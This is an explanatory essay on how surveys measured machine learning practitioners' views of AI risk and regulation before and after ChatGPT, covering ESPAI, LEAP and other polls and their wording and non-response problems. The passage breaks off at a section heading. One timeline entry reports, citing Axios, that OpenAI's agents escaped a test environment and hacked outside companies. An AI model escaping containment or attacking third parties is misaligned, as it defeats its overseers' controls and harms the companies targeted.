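# How machine learning practitioners' views on AI risk and regulation changed after ChatGPT

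## Who the practitioners are and what they thought before ChatGPT

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It underlies almost all current artificial intelligence (AI), including ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gave the general public access to a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Within months, newspapers and legislatures were discussing whether AI might escape human control and what governments should do about it, questions that had mostly been debated inside a few research groups. The people who build AI systems joined the debate, and politicians and reporters often cite them as "AI experts", as though the field had one opinion.

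### Practitioners and safety specialists

Practitioners are people who build or study machine learning systems for a living and whose main work is not AI safety. Published researchers work in universities and company laboratories and write papers for conferences such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Engineers in industry put models into products and mostly don't publish. A third group builds models at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This group is small, but its members see new models before anyone else, and their pay depends on how well those models do.

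Safety specialists work mainly on preventing harm from advanced AI, through research or policy. They need to be counted separately from practitioners, mainly because many of them chose the work out of an existing concern about the danger. Their concern is therefore poor evidence of what persuades anyone else. If their number grows, a sample that mixes them with practitioners will also show rising concern even if nobody has changed their mind.

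The two groups also know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the concepts worried least about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may keep concern low, but people who find the arguments weak may also stop reading about them early. A correlation from a single survey cannot show which explanation is right. Explaining the concepts better would change many minds only if the first one is.

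Most surveys of practitioners sample conference authors, because papers list names and usually email addresses. A pollster can therefore identify the whole population, write to everyone in it and calculate the response rate. No comparable list exists of the engineers who build recommendation systems at a retailer or fraud detectors at a bank. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which began in 2016, has the same limit; *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports its 2022 wave. Even the industry respondents in such samples are unusual. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), a survey of researchers who work on human language, 62% of those employed in industry called their jobs "publication-oriented".

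In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the organisers of ESPAI still left out the main AI ethics conferences. She had been invited to take part but did not reply, because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspected that such non-replies skew the results. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) recruited through mailing lists instead, but its two surveys yielded only 98 and 86 usable responses, and with open recruitment of this kind it is unclear whom the respondents represent.

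### What "risk" and "regulation" can mean

People who call AI risky may mean different things. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, such as a cyberattack or the design of a biological weapon. Present harms are those that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as misinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. The categories overlap (fraud is also misuse), but a researcher can consistently consider biased hiring software urgent and human extinction a fantasy, or the reverse.

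The surveys in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* covered some of these in separate items on existential risk, economic inequality, and oppression and discrimination. These items measured whether respondents considered each a relevant issue for AI research and development, not how likely they thought it was. People in the field also share informal estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero.

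"Regulation" is just as loose a term. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested something similar, an agency like the US aviation regulator with power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Liability lets developers build what they like but makes them pay for the damage. Disclosure rules require companies to publish safety tests or report accidents. Limits on open weights would restrict the publication of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who downloads them run and modify the model. A pause stops training above some level for a time, whereas pacing means being able to slow development deliberately if necessary.

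A practitioner may want mandatory disclosure but think licensing would favor the largest companies. A survey that asks only whether AI "should be regulated" groups that person with someone who wants all frontier training to stop.

### The 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors

The most detailed evidence of practitioners' views on governance before ChatGPT comes from a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019, they invited 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat fewer citations. The team saw no alarming response bias but acknowledged that the sample may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products.

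Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public interest if those organisations could strongly shape the development of advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). They trusted scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations most, with average scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, respondents put relatively more trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and ranked Facebook last of the American firms. They gave national governments and armed forces low scores. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 that the American public had given it a year earlier. The public trusted the UN less than the respondents did, giving it 1.06.

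This ranking is awkward for regulation because scientific associations cannot license or fine anybody, and practitioners had little confidence in the national governments that can. But people who distrust a government may still support some of its rules, and the trust question did not cover particular powers.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage various problems over the next ten years. Almost every item averaged about 2.5 out of 3. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance, which are mostly present harms and engineering failures. Researchers rated "value alignment", explained in the questionnaire as AI being safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, as less important than the public did.

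Support for safety research was nevertheless broad. In 2019, 68% said that the field should give AI safety more priority than it then had, compared with 47% in the 2016 wave of ESPAI. However, the two surveys defined safety research differently. The 2016 version described it as work aimed primarily at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, and included research on long-term existential risk among its examples. The 2019 version described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the change in wording rather than a change in beliefs, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues raise themselves.

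About 15% of respondents called themselves "very familiar" with AI safety, a label the questionnaire associated with having worked on the topic. The sample of conference authors may therefore include some safety specialists, though a researcher can write one paper on robustness without specializing in safety.

The survey also provides a rough baseline for views on openness. While 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most of the rest thought sharing the model should be encouraged, so the low figure doesn't show support for legal limits on open weights. The survey also found that 59% agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of a paper before publishing it. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

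Respondents had much stronger views on weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons were strongly opposed by 58%, compared with 6% for military logistics software. Those who opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons then saw a list of actions they might take if their own employer took up such work. Of this group, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. As a share of everyone who answered about weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and a quarter said they would speak out in public.

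These are statements about a hypothetical employer, and it is easier to threaten to resign than to resign. But in 2018 about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision contract with the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew it; 59% of the 2019 respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Practitioners were thus willing to act collectively against their employers before ChatGPT, though more over a particular use of AI than over the technology itself. Military use was still an issue in 2026, when nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

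### The 2022 survey of language researchers

In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field closest to it, natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers can handle human language. They defined their population as anyone with at least two papers in the past three years at the conferences of the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Of these 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) took part. Among the respondents, 73% were in academia and 58% were American, compared with 35% of ACL members. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, and Michael and colleagues say Twitter use is probably one of the largest sources of bias in the sample.

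Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, strongly or weakly, with no neutral option. The most famous statement called it plausible that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" could result this century from decisions that AI systems make. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, strongly or weakly.

"Plausible" sets no probability, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 50% could both honestly agree with the statement. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control, and in their comments respondents interpreted it in many ways, including as covering malfunctions that lead to the launch of weapons. Others objected that AI systems make no decisions of their own, since humans choose the data, the design and the uses. Some found nuclear war too strong a comparison and would have accepted a milder one, from which Michael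 and colleagues infer that 36% understates serious concern about AI's negative effects. That inference is fair for harm in general, but the figure could just as well be too high as an estimate of how many feared existential catastrophe.

Agreement was higher among women (46%) and respondents from underrepresented minorities (53%). The survey team suggests that harms already falling on these groups may have made them more pessimistic about managing dangerous technology in future. If so, respondents separated present harms from catastrophic risk less than people did in later public disputes. Even so, 87% of respondents expected NLP research to do good on balance, and 23% both expected this and thought catastrophe was plausible. Respondents split on whether understanding the development, benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as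 a human's, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, with 58% saying it should.

Another item was that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. 41% agreed, so a substantial minority of the field was open to regulation before ChatGPT. The team meant the item to cover support for any regulation at all, but respondents wanted to know which uses it covered and whether general laws on privacy or energy counted. Almost a third underestimated the support, guessing that fewer than one in five of their colleagues would agree.

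The catastrophe item became news only in April 2023, through a summary in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual compendium of AI statistics. Michael and colleagues had given each statement a short label for their own charts, in this case "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which respondents never saw. The Stanford report printed these labels without the full statements. It gave the survey's dates and credited its authors, but reporters often dropped both. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, presented the result as the finding of a new Stanford report and at one point called the respondents "Stanford researchers". By early May, Fortune (2023) was citing a "Stanford University survey published in April".

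Coverage also changed the statement's wording. In *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) replaced "plausible" with "possible", though she reported that more researchers disagreed than agreed. The company Atlas VPN went furthest and wrote that experts believed AI "will cause" such a catastrophe, in a press release preserved in Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*.

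The 36% was measured before both ChatGPT's release and the widely reported call for a pause. Readers in April 2023 could easily have taken it for the field's reaction to those events. For measuring how views changed, the wrong date is a more serious error than the wrong verb, because it treats a baseline as evidence of alarm after ChatGPT.

### Timeline, November 2022 to autumn 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
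- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.
- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes public that he has left Google and warns of AI's dangers.
- 30 May 2023: Leading researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
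- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigns and criticises the company's priorities.
- 4 June 2024: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.
- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
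- 29 September 2025: The same governor signs SB 53, a narrower law centred on disclosure.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- June 2026: Anthropic calls for a verifiable way to pause development, as The Next Web recounts.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
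- Late July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others back a letter in favour of open weights, which Anthropic does not sign, as Willison (2026) notes.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counts over 1,200 signatures a day later.
- 8 October 2026: Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of frontier companies are themselves calling for a slowdown.
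- 7 November 2026: Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

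## Surveys repeated over time

Measuring a change in views requires putting the same questions to the same kind of people at different times. For practitioners, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes closest to this. AI Impacts, a research group, has published three waves with nearly identical questions, from 2016, the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two.

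For the 2022 wave, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it added four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) and wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in any of the six the year before. 2,778 people responded, 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the 2023 results as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares all three waves.

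Each wave of the survey draws a new sample, so the results cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. The last two waves were about fourteen months apart. GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters and the first government moves towards regulation all came in that period, so a difference between the two waves cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone. The published results include no question about regulation. The closest questions are one about the priority of safety research and, in 2023 only, one about the pace of progress.

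### What moved and what did not

A dash in the table marks a wave for which the two papers give no figure.

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely good long-run outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
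| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, median (mean) | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Extinction or similar from loss of control, median (mean) | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
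| Blame concern about AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstanding | – | 59% | 55% |

Respondents' forecast dates changed most. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent estimated when HLMI would arrive by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Between 2022 and 2023 that year moved 13 years earlier, after changing by only one year in the previous six. The date for "full automation of labour", which concerns occupations instead of tasks, moved 48 years earlier.

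The four new venues might have brought in people with different expectations. To check, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, and those who had not. The two groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation, so the wider recruitment explains little of either shift. But the paper gives separate figures only for dates. For the risk questions, it has only a general statement that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample.

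Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. The shifts were smaller partly because these forecasts covered shorter periods, as respondents expected AI to do most of the tasks within about ten years anyway.

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe did not rise. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in every wave, though it may be less stable than it seems, because the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors offered the same five outcomes and got a median of 2%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points, which is too much to be sampling error. If these figures are taken at face value,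 practitioners became somewhat less worried in the year AI risk became front-page news.

There are two reasons not to take it at face value. Answers to the questions that asked directly about extinction hardly changed. For extinction from "future AI advances", the published sample sizes and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the change in the mean that runs from a fall of three percentage points to a rise of four. The 2022 figure rests on only 149 people, so a small shift in either direction could have gone undetected, but not a large rise in alarm.

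The other reason is that many more people abandoned the 2022 survey. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and the question about long-run outcomes got 559 answers from 738 respondents. If people impatient with talk of catastrophe were more likely to quit, the 2022 figure was too high and some of the fall reflects who answered rather than a change in views. Grace and colleagues do not explain the fall. They note that the mean probability of extremely good outcomes also dropped slightly, so answers moved away from both extremes.

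Support for safety research rose a great deal, but mostly before ChatGPT. In ESPAI, which kept its definition of safety research, support rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. The further two-point rise in 2023 is within the margin of error. Half of the 2023 questionnaires added work on bias to the examples of safety research, but this made no difference to the answers. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar rise by 2019, using a milder definition and a slightly lower figure for 2016. Since support also rose in ESPAI, the change of wording cannot fully explain that earlier rise.

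Other measures of how seriously practitioners take the problem also rose early and then levelled off. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a highly advanced AI system will do exactly what it is asked, even when the request fails to express what people really want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Answers in 2022 were similar, and respondents in both years rated the problem as more important than those in 2016 had. Most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In all three waves, the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, is broadly correct.

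In 2022, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, after the open letters and the warnings from famous researchers, 55% said so. The question doesn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so a respondent might think the public is wrong about robots and still worry about something else. But the results give no support to the idea that the field came to share the public's alarm in 2023.

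### Present harms and the pace of progress in 2023

AI Impacts added two questions in 2023 that bear on policy, so neither has an earlier figure. In one, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares answering "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for:

- the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (86%)
- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
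- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worsening economic inequality (71%)

When the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh. Even the lowest-ranked scenario worried more than 30% of respondents. Respondents could have been concerned because they thought a scenario was likely or because they thought it would be terrible, and their answers do not distinguish the two. In 2019, practitioners also ranked present harms and misuse above a loss of control, though the two lists contain different items.

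The other new question was which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that 15.6% chose "much faster", 22.8% "somewhat faster", 26.9% the current speed, 29.9% "somewhat slower" and 4.8% "much slower". Similar shares therefore chose faster progress (about 38%) and slower progress (about 35%), but about three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower".

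Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the usual objection that a slowdown would let a less careful rival take the lead, so the question was, if anything, biased towards slowing down. It did not mention any law or agreement that might cause the change, so it is a poor measure of support for a pause. Later polls have asked more directly about slowing AI.

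### Four wordings of the extinction question

The headline that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" combines answers to four questions. For one question, every respondent was told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they specified different causes or periods.

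| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Some of these differences make sense. A catastrophe within a century is less likely than one at any time, and respondents gave it a lower probability. But a catastrophe from loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it a median probability twice as high, as they did in 2022, probably because naming a mechanism makes an event easier to imagine. This is a framing effect, in which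 the wording of a question changes people's answers without a difference in belief.

The mean also differs between the long-run question and the direct ones, although the same people answered both. The long-run question made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably lowered the share they gave each one, while the direct questions offered no alternatives to extinction. Switching from one wording to another moves the mean by up to ten points, far more than the mean for any direct question changed between 2022 and 2023. Comparisons across years are therefore reliable only when the wording is the same.

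None of the wordings covers only extinction. AI Impacts chose the broader phrase to include outcomes that would amount to the end of humanity even if some people survived. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method dated 31 October 2025, lead researcher Katja Grace lists the broad wording among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she concedes that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

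Framing also affected answers about timing. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. AI Impacts used both versions in every wave and combined the answers, so framing should not distort comparisons over time. Even the later of the two forecasts was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, which had put HLMI 37 years away.

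### How much non-response could matter

The 15% response rate leaves room for a very different picture of the field. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, and *n* the unknown share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share of everyone contacted is then *rs* + (1 − *r*)*n*. With *r* at 15% and *s* between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, the result depends almost entirely on *n*:

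| If non-respondents ... | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| would never give 10% or more | 6% to 8% |
| would do so half as often as respondents | 22% to 29% |
| would do so as often as respondents | 38% to 51% |
| would always do so | 91% to 93% |

The first and last rows are implausible, but they show how little can be concluded from the survey without an assumption about the 85% who did not respond. Even the lowest figure represents roughly a thousand published researchers, which is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk seriously. Grace cites that claim as one of her main reasons for running the survey. The result is often repeated as "half of AI researchers", which is accurate only if the third row is nearly right.

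AI Impacts relied mostly on public records to learn about the majority who did not respond to its survey. The team looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

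Most of these gaps seem to matter little for the risk estimates. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median for extinction, 5%. Margaret Mitchell guessed in Scientific American that junior people would be more likely to answer, and the citation figures support this. But 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as the 58% of all respondents who did. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so having too few of them would make the field look less worried than it is. This check is limited because it compares demographic groups. Two professors of the same age and rank can differ in their interest in extinction, which might determine whether they answer but does not show up in a citation count.

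The FAQ gives further arguments against selection bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it offered $50, which gave indifferent people a reason to take part. On average, 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction as the whole group, 5%, so the result was not produced by people who had long been worried. This last argument is the strongest, because it excludes most of the people who could have recognised the survey or its organisers.

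About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, and they could see up to three pages of questions first, the third of which mentions extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts offered non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are far too few to estimate anything, but their answers confirm that some practitioners stay away because of their opinions. The FAQ's reassurance about people dropping out applies to 2023, and the dropout problem was much worse in 2022.

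AI Impacts estimates the number of safety specialists in the sample from the 10.3% who had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of such machines. That is a reasonable upper limit on specialists, but a wider group, about 40% of respondents, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the topic. The published figures conflict on how much more this wider group worried. In one table by Grace and colleagues, 71% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The medians on the direct extinction questions were 9% and 5%, a gap that fits the rest of the data better.

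Non-response distorts comparisons between years less than it distorts the level of concern measured in any one year, because the bias largely cancels out if the same kinds of people decline each time. That may not be true of ESPAI. By late 2023, the survey was much better known and researchers had publicly taken sides in the argument about extinction, so the people who declined then may have had stronger reasons than those who declined in 2022.

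### Do the questions presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk and thought few respondents were doing any. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts from urgent problems that already exist.

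Only the question on long-run outcomes told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The three direct questions referred to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so respondents could answer that no such advances would happen. They nevertheless gave higher estimates on these questions. The assumption therefore does not seem to have inflated the estimates, although respondents who had just been told to imagine HLMI may still have had it in mind when they answered the direct questions.

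The estimates went up when a question named a mechanism, human inability to control AI, contrary to what van Erven meant to show with his point about mechanisms. A more specific survey, of the kind he and Dietterich wanted, might be better science, but nothing suggests that it would produce lower estimates.

Dietterich's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that simply asking for the probability of extinction and providing a box for a percentage may suggest that a sensible answer is a few per cent. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. In the FAQ, Grace replies that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave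 10% or far more. She adds that only one experiment has found such a large effect, and that its participants had less mathematical training. These are fair points about the median estimate, but they leave open how firmly respondents hold numbers they produced during a survey with a median length of 16 minutes.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has made AI one of its main concerns. Some researchers told Scientific American that such funders may have shaped the framing. Grace replied that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis in advance, published the questions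 and anonymised data, and reported a fall in the mean risk estimate, which is not the result an alarmist would want. Funders may more plausibly have influenced the choice of subject. ESPAI has four questions on extinction-level outcomes, and its published results include none on whether governments should regulate AI.

### The 2024 reanalysis and the missing wave

Because the data are public, other people can check the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, did so for the dates in the 2023 wave, but not for the questions about risk. His main criticism was of how the results were presented. Doing every task (HLMI) and doing every occupation ought to be roughly the same achievement, yet the 2023 respondents put them 69 years apart, so readers could choose which date to cite. Of 20 academic works citing the preprint, seven gave a date for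 either, and six of those mentioned only HLMI, the earlier of the two.

Adamczewski combined the two questions with equal weight and took the median respondent instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also showed that the middle half of respondents' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended his report, and the group plans to use his code in future waves of the survey.

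This weakens the claim that practitioners expect human-level AI by 2047. It has much less effect on the claim that their expectations changed, since both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 under the original method. However, Adamczewski did not apply his own method to the 2022 data, so the size of the shift in the combined date is unknown.

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but has been slow to report the results. In reply to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon. Three months later the FAQ again described them as "coming soon", and it still did in June 2026, by which time a reader had left a comment prodding her about the phrase. Only a few fragments have come out, including the twelve explanations from non-respondents.

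As of mid-2026, the published series ends in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it covers only the first reaction. A 2025 survey led from University College London reached more researchers, with a response rate of 4%, but it cannot extend the series because it asked different questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run until 2028. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it may eventually show whether individuals change their minds, which ESPAI cannot do. Most of its questions are about events that will clearly either happen or not, so researchers will also be able to check whose predictions were right.

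Practitioners are a minority of LEAP's experts. When the institute published the first three waves in autumn 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group included staff of organisations such as GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, many of whom would count as safety specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 "superforecasters", who predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

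An average over all the experts is therefore a poor guide to practitioners' views unless the groups agree. They seem to agree on forecasts of progress. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Most groups had only about 70 people, so the comparisons could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The groups could also agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about how dangerous it is or what governments should do.

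The first three waves covered the general speed of progress, AI in science, and adoption and social effects. They cannot show a trend because each covered a different subject. They also provided little information about catastrophic risk, which the institute has promised to include later. The panel's forecasts do differ from those of the heads of the frontier AI companies. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Dario Amodei had said in May 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

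The institute misreported one of LEAP's most quotable results. It had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

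Readers on an online forum pointed out two errors. First, the closest of three scenarios may still be a poor match, so picking the rapid one would not mean that its events had happened. Second, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, an expert who felt almost certain that AI would progress moderately could still answer 23% because they expected that share of colleagues to disagree.

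The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report in November 2025 to present the figures as expected shares of panellists. The experts' own probability for rapid progress cannot be calculated from their answers, so the 23% cannot be compared with any of ESPAI's earlier probabilities to measure how opinion changed.

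## Surveys that asked researchers what worries them

ESPAI asked researchers how likely a catastrophe was. A team at University College London (UCL) thought that was the wrong question, and in the summer of 2024 asked a larger group what worried them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also polled its community for a report published in March 2025. Both surveys describe opinion about two years after ChatGPT's release, but neither had an earlier wave, so they cannot show how much opinion had changed.

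### Who answered the UCL survey

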